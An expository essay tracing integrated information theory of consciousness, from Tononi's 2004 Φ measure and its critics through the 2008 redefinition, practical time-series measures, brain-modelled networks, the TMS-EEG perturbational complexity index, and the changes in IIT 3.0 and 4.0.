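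Tononi's rule for choosing between descriptions was to use the scale of space and time at which Φ is highest. In the brain, Φ might be higher for small columns of neurons that fire together than for single neurons, and it would be very low for whole brain areas. Over a tenth of a millisecond, no signal could cross from one half of the brain to the other, so Φ would be zero. Over about a hundred milliseconds, Φ would be much higher, and over longer periods the effects of a perturbation would fade.

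The critics replied that this rule cannot work in practice, because Φ can grow without limit even in a simple class of networks. The reply is weaker than it sounds for a network of fixed size, because the rule picks the n-bit description from the two above, though nobody could check every other possible description. The reply is decisive for the oscillators, because every division of the cycle has a finer one with a higher Φ, so no maximum exists.

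Seth and colleagues acknowledged that C_N also changes with the choice of variables, but they considered this less serious because nobody had proposed C_N as a fundamental quantity equal to the amount of experience. They also doubted that any single number could describe consciousness. In Rockefeller University's *Measuring awareness is not as simple as a single number*, Reeke compares using a single number to measuring an economy by its gross domestic product alone, which gives the economy's size but leaves out most of the detail.

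### The 2008 redefinition

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, replaced the 2004 measure with one, written as a lowercase φ, that depends on the system's current state. The calculation treats every possible previous state as equally likely, then works out which could have led to the current one. The more possibilities the current state rules out, the more information the system has generated. Integrated information is the information that remains after accounting for what the parts rule out on their own, measured, as in 2004, across the weakest link between them.

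One of their examples has three units, each of which switches on only if the other two were both on a moment before. If only the third unit is on now, the previous state must have had only the first two on. This rules out seven of the eight possible states, so the system generates 3 bits. If all three units are off, four previous states are possible, so the system generates only 1 bit. The 2004 measure gave a system one value for its whole repertoire, whatever its current state. The two measures agree on the pairs that copy each other, giving 2 bits for one pair and zero for two unconnected pairs taken together.

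Under the new definition, only an element's outputs count as its state, because it can affect other elements only through them. For the critics' network, this rules out the description with n bits and leaves the one based on signs. Balduzzi and Tononi also prove that a network of binary elements integrates at most 1 bit on average, whatever its size, if all the elements follow the same rule, connections run from every element to every element, and each element sends the same signal to all.

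The 2006 network fits that description, and its φ is zero. Its last unit determines the next sign of every unit, including itself. Splitting that unit from the others loses no information, because that unit's sign contains all the information the network has about its past.

Φ depends on which parts of a system are treated as its elements. Suppose one component copies another, and each has 2ⁿ possible outputs. If each component is treated as a single element, the two integrate n bits. But if each component consists of n binary units, and each unit in the second copies one unit in the first, the system is n separate pairs and the whole integrates no information. Balduzzi and Tononi conclude that one must analyse a system in terms of its elementary components. They assume that their elements are indivisible and leave the conditions for indivisibility to later work.

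This conflicts with the 2004 rule, which would select the two large components because they give the higher value. The definition also requires each element to have a finite number of outputs, so it prevents the infinite value for the oscillators only if someone first decides how finely to divide their cycles.

### Measures for real recordings

The 2008 measure was no easier to apply to a brain. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (2011), Barrett and Seth point out that it works only for systems that have discrete states and whose next state depends on the present one alone, and that such systems are unusual in biology. They proposed two replacements that researchers could calculate from recordings, and other measures followed. These measures use a system's spontaneous activity instead of injected noise.

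Researchers later proposed several versions of integrated information. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared five of them, along with a related measure called causal density, on small simulated networks. They found that no two of the six measures consistently agreed.

In one test, Mediano and colleagues applied random disturbances to two connected units and made the disturbances more and more alike. As the disturbances become identical, the units become copies of each other, so a good measure should fall to zero. Only three of the six measures did. One grew towards infinity, one did not change, and one became negative. The measure that became negative subtracts the information in the parts from the information in the whole, and it behaved so erratically throughout that they doubted it would be useful for real data.

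They also compared six networks of eight units. Four of the six measures were highest for a simple ring in which each unit influences only the next. Three of those four ranked the networks in largely the same order, and their rankings correlated negatively, at about −0.4, with a standard index of small-world structure, the kind of wiring that selection for high C_N had produced in 2000. With only six networks, this is weak evidence.

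## What the 2004 paper claims about brains and other systems

Tononi proposed that the amount of consciousness in a physical system is the Φ of a complex, and that the kind depends on the effective information between the complex's elements. The elements' current activity determines which particular experience the complex is having.

These claims go well beyond those of 1998. As Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory*, the dynamic core hypothesis offered no sufficient basis for consciousness. The 2004 theory offers one, because it treats every complex as a subject of experience, whatever it is made of.

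### Two systems with the same Φ

People with damage to the colour areas of the cortex can no longer see colours, imagine them, remember them or dream in them. Someone who loses the use of both retinas as an adult can still imagine, remember and dream in colour. Tononi concluded that the quality of an experience depends on how certain cortical areas are organised, not on the signals that reach them from the eyes.

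Two systems of four elements illustrate what kind of organisation Tononi had in mind. In the divergent system, element 1 sends equally strong connections to the other three. In the chain, element 1 connects to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Both have a Φ of 10 bits, but their effective information, shown here in approximate bits, follows different patterns:

| Cut | Divergent: from the part with element 1 | Divergent: back to it | Chain: from the part with element 1 | Chain: back to it |
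|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4 / 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 4 / 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 / 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1, 2 / 3, 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1, 3 / 2, 4 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1, 4 / 2, 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The chain has one value of 20 bits because two connections, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, cross that cut in the same direction.

Tononi treats such a table as describing a *qualia space*. Each element is an axis, the effective information sets the angles between the axes, and an element's activity gives a position along its axis. An experience is a point in this space. Even if the same elements were active in both systems, the experiences would differ because the spaces have different shapes.

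Tononi argues that inactive elements also affect what a person experiences. Suppose a person sees a plain blue field while the neurons for red are silent. He argues that removing those silent neurons would make the person see some less specific colour instead of blue. Without the neurons for shapes, sounds and thoughts as well, the remaining system would detect blue much as a photodiode detects light.

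The theory predicts that effective information is higher between the neurons for blue and red than between either group and the neurons for a trumpet's blare, since the two colours seem more alike. Checking this for a whole complex would be infeasible, because a complex of n elements has 2ⁿ − 2 values of effective information, which is 14 for four elements and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. A complete table of these values would also describe only how experiences relate to each other, and the 2004 paper gives no rule for telling from the values alone whether a region of the space is colour or sound.

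### Networks modelled on the brain

To connect the quantity of consciousness with anatomy, Tononi calculated Φ for small networks whose wiring imitated parts of the nervous system:

| Network | Highest Φ, in bits | Φ of a larger complex around it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight elements, wiring optimised for Φ | 74 | none |
| The same amount of wiring, spread evenly | 20 | none |
| The same amount of wiring, in four separate modules | 20 in each | none |
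| Cerebellum-like, three modules of eight elements | 20 in each | 5 |
| Cortex-like, with three input pathways | 61 | 10 |
| Cortex-like, with three output pathways | 61 | 10 |
| Cortex-like, with three loops that leave and return | 63 | 10 |
| Two joined hemispheres of eight elements | 72 | 10 |
| The same hemispheres after separation | 61 in each | low |

The network started with random connection strengths. After optimisation for high Φ, every element had its own pattern of connections and could reach every other element, so the network was both specialised and integrated.

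The cerebellum contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex, yet damage to it has little effect on consciousness. Tononi attributes this to how little distant patches of the cerebellum interact. In the model, each module forms its own complex, and all 24 elements together reach only 5 bits of integrated information.

The input pathways in the model correspond to nerves from the eyes. They strongly influence the main complex but stay outside it, because each affects the rest only through the element where it enters. This would explain why people don't notice the changes in retinal activity during a blink. Tononi gives the same explanation for the brainstem's reticular formation, which keeps the cortex awake. A single element that projected to all eight elements of a 61-bit complex also stayed outside it.

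Another model had three groups of four elements, representing visual, auditory and more general areas. Together they formed a complex of 61 bits. When Tononi inactivated the auditory group, the complex shrank to the other eight elements but kept 57 bits. The boundary of consciousness could therefore shift, as the dynamic core hypothesis required, with little change in the amount of consciousness.

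These results show that the theory can reproduce known facts, but they are weak evidence that it is true. The networks are linear and have at most a few dozen elements, and Tononi already knew which parts of the brain matter for consciousness when he designed the networks. Any network of nearly separate modules will have a low Φ as a whole, so the explanation of the cerebellum depends on whether its real wiring is as modular as the model's, and nobody had measured the Φ of a cerebellum or a cortex.

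The exact figures deserve even less weight. They depend on the noise level that Tononi chose, and according to *A new measure based on degree distribution that links information theory*, the dispute over the covariance calculation behind the earlier work on C_N also applies to this version of Φ. The figures also scale strangely with size, since the two joined hemispheres have 16 elements but a Φ of 72 bits, slightly less than that of the optimised network of eight elements.

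### Magnetic stimulation during sleep

Sleep allowed a more demanding test, because the wiring stays the same while consciousness fades. Sean Hill and Tononi built a computer model of the visual thalamocortical system. When the network was in waking mode, different disturbances produced different responses. In sleep mode, any disturbance switched the whole network into either its active or its silent phase. The 2004 theory therefore predicted that a sleeping cortex would respond to stimulation either very little or in much the same way each time.

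Experiments already under way when the paper appeared combined transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) with electroencephalography (EEG). In TMS, a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that makes the neurons beneath it fire. EEG records the response through electrodes on the scalp.

Marcello Massimini, Tononi and colleagues published the first results in 2005. They stimulated the premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement. When the participants were awake, waves of activity travelled to connected areas several centimetres away and lasted about 300 milliseconds. In non-REM sleep the initial response was stronger, but it ended after about 150 milliseconds and did not spread, which showed a loss of integration. In 2007 the group found that stronger pulses near the top of the head could trigger a slow wave across much of the sleeping cortex, but the wave was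 stereotyped, which showed a loss of differentiation.

In 2013 the group combined the two in one number, the *perturbational complexity index* (PCI). To calculate it, researchers mark which parts of the cortex respond significantly at each moment after a pulse, write the result as a table of ones and zeros, and measure how far a compression algorithm can shorten the table. A local or uniform response compresses well, so the PCI is high only when the response is both widespread and varied.

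PCI values ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 in healthy people who were awake, and from 0.12 to 0.31 in non-REM sleep or under any of three anaesthetics. In 2016 the researchers tested PCI on 150 people whose state they could establish from reports, and a cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. They then measured PCI in patients with brain injuries who couldn't communicate. It was above the cutoff in 36 of 38 patients who showed minimal signs of consciousness, and in 9 of 43 who showed none. According to Sarasso and colleagues, international guidelines for diagnosing such patients now recommend tests based on measures of this kind.

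### Why PCI does not confirm Φ

PCI and Φ are both based on the idea that consciousness requires integration and differentiation, and the success of PCI is good evidence for that idea. But PCI does not use most of what is specific to Φ. Researchers calculate PCI without searching for a weakest link or comparing sets of neurons to find the boundary of a complex. They stimulate one site at a time, whereas the 2004 definition of Φ requires trying every possible pattern of output from one part of a set of neurons.

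*Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) describes PCI as a direct operationalization of the theory. Barrett and colleagues reject this and call PCI a proxy. No one can calculate both PCI and Φ for a brain and put a limit on the difference, as physicists can when they use Newton's laws to approximate general relativity for a rocket's path. Like the 2008 measure, the current Φ requires a system whose next state depends only on its present one, so it has no defined value for a brain. Barrett and colleagues add that PCI results are arguably just as compatible with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available.

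Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring Φ. In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) used brain scans from humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. They calculated how much information two brain regions together carry about their future, beyond what each carries alone. This quantity fell under every anaesthetic except one drug combination in mice, and it recovered when people woke up or when electrical stimulation of the thalamus roused anaesthetised macaques. It also fell in macaques under ketamine, although PCI stays high in people who dream under that drug. The measure is averaged over pairs of regions, so it cannot identify a complex either.

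In *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, Onoda (2026) applied the current formula to recordings of individual neurons in 19 mice and 11 rats. Onoda sorted the neurons into four groups, counted a group as "on" if any of its neurons fired within a short time window, and estimated how often each of the 16 possible states led to each of the others. In the visual cortex of the mice, Φ was lower in non-REM sleep than in waking, but the neurons also fired less. When Onoda deleted spikes at random to equalise the firing rates, the difference in Φ disappeared. Φ was still lower in REM sleep than in waking, which fits poorly with the theory's prediction that dreaming brains have high Φ.

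Data from the rats' frontal cortex supported the theory better. With windows of about a quarter of a second, Φ was clearly lower in non-REM than in REM sleep, even at equal firing rates, though the difference between non-REM sleep and waking was borderline. But with windows below a tenth of a second, Φ was higher in non-REM sleep than in REM sleep or waking. Onoda's groups of neurons are not the indivisible elements that the theory requires, and the probabilities come from observation alone, which can't rule out common causes.

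### The silent brain

Tononi concluded that if experience is the same thing as integrated information, it is a fundamental quantity like mass or charge, and any system has it to the extent that it integrates information. Most natural and artificial systems would be conscious to some degree, although high levels of consciousness probably require something like a complex brain. Engineers could build a conscious artifact by giving it a complex of high Φ, and could also design the quality of its experience.

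Because Φ measures what a system could do, a brain in which no neuron fired but every neuron was ready to respond would be conscious, perhaps that nothing was happening. If the synapses between neurons were blocked and electrodes made every neuron fire exactly as in a conscious person, the brain would be unconscious. Tononi defends measuring what a system could do by imagining a patient who wakes from a coma for one second. The patient is conscious during that second, even though the brain has time to enter only a few of its possible states.

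Edelman and Seth see consciousness as a process, so in their view a brain in which nothing happens has none. In *Theories and measures of consciousness*, they and their co-authors treat complexity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and separate the aspects researchers can measure from those they cannot. Their simple network with unlimited Φ was one reason to doubt that a high value is enough. Another came from Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection. As Rockefeller University summarised the argument, nobody programs a brain, so it has to learn what its signals mean by interacting with the world. A measure of the brain's wiring at one moment leaves out that history.

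Tononi agreed that a body, an environment, language and emotion help a brain to develop high Φ, but denied that a conscious system needs them. His main evidence is REM sleep, when people have vivid experiences while largely cut off from their surroundings. This shows that consciousness can continue without much contact with the world, but not that it could arise without any, because every dreamer has already spent time awake.

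The claim about the silent brain is harder to test because a person would need neural activity to report an experience or to form a memory of it to report later.

The two sides were closer on whether artifacts could be conscious. In *Biology of Consciousness*, Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011) offered a strictly biological account based on reentrant activity, but concluded that there was enough evidence to consider building a conscious artifact. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) argue that present-day computers would not be conscious even if they did everything people do, because consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, not its abilities.

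In a 2026 paper, Barrett, Seth and colleagues examined a case similar to the silent brain, a grid of inactive logic gates. Under the current theory, the grid's Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger. They argue that its experience would still be minimal, an empty space that never changes, so a high Φ alone should not count as "more consciousness". In their view, a rich conscious life also requires the system's state to keep changing, which revives part of the 2006 objection.

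### What later versions changed

The theory still involves finding sets of elements that lose information when divided, treating all possible states as equally likely, and using the scale of space and time at which integration is highest. Inactive elements still contribute to experience.

The 2004 rule allows complexes to overlap, so the split-brain model contains three subjects of experience, one in each hemisphere and a much dimmer one that includes both hemispheres and the element that connects to them. Version 3.0 of the theory, published in 2014, ruled out such overlap by adding a principle called *exclusion*, under which only the set with the highest integrated information among overlapping sets is conscious.

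Tononi and Boly base exclusion on the definite borders of experience. A person sees the whole visual field and doesn't have a second experience of only its left half, or a larger one that extends behind the head. Barrett and colleagues consider exclusion a reasonable assumption but don't think introspection makes it obvious. If a less conscious subject shared some of a person's neurons, the person couldn't notice it.

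Exclusion also changes which things the theory counts as conscious. According to Barrett and colleagues, every piece of matter then belongs to exactly one conscious entity at a time, and most of these entities are so small that Tononi calls them "ontological dust". Tables and planets probably aren't conscious as wholes.

Since Balduzzi and Tononi redefined it in 2008, the measure of consciousness has also depended on the system's current state, so its value can change from moment to moment even if the wiring doesn't.

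*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published in 2023, uses two quantities where the 2004 theory used one. System integrated information identifies the complexes. Φ now measures the total integrated information in a structure made up of the causes and effects of every subset of a complex and the overlaps among them. This structure also replaces the table of effective information as the account of the quality of experience. For example, a grid of neurons, each connected to its neighbours, is supposed to explain why visual experience feels spread out in space.

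According to *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, a conscious system must have a repertoire of possible states and also make one particular state more probable, and increasing one can reduce the other. A large repertoire is therefore no longer an advantage in every respect.
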